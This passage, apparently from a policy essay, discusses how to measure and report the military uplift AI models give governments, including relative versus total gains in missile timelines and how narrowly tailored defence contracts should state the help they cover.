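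Part of the disagreement is about whether to count relative or total gains. Suppose a model lets a government field a missile ten months sooner and a rival field one six months sooner. The government's lead grows by four months, which it would regard as a success. Both countries also have their missiles earlier, which matters more to anyone in range of either. A study can report both figures, but its measurements don't determine which should guide a decision.

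Evaluators should use the same method and units for every customer, whether a domestic shipyard or a foreign missile plant, and report the result before anyone labels it a benefit or a harm. Otherwise a company could exempt its own government by not measuring. A developer that signs a tailored contract could also state in advance which stages it will help with. Agreeing to help find faults in an air-defence radar is a much narrower commitment than agreeing to help a factory double its missile output, although both could fall under the same general exception.
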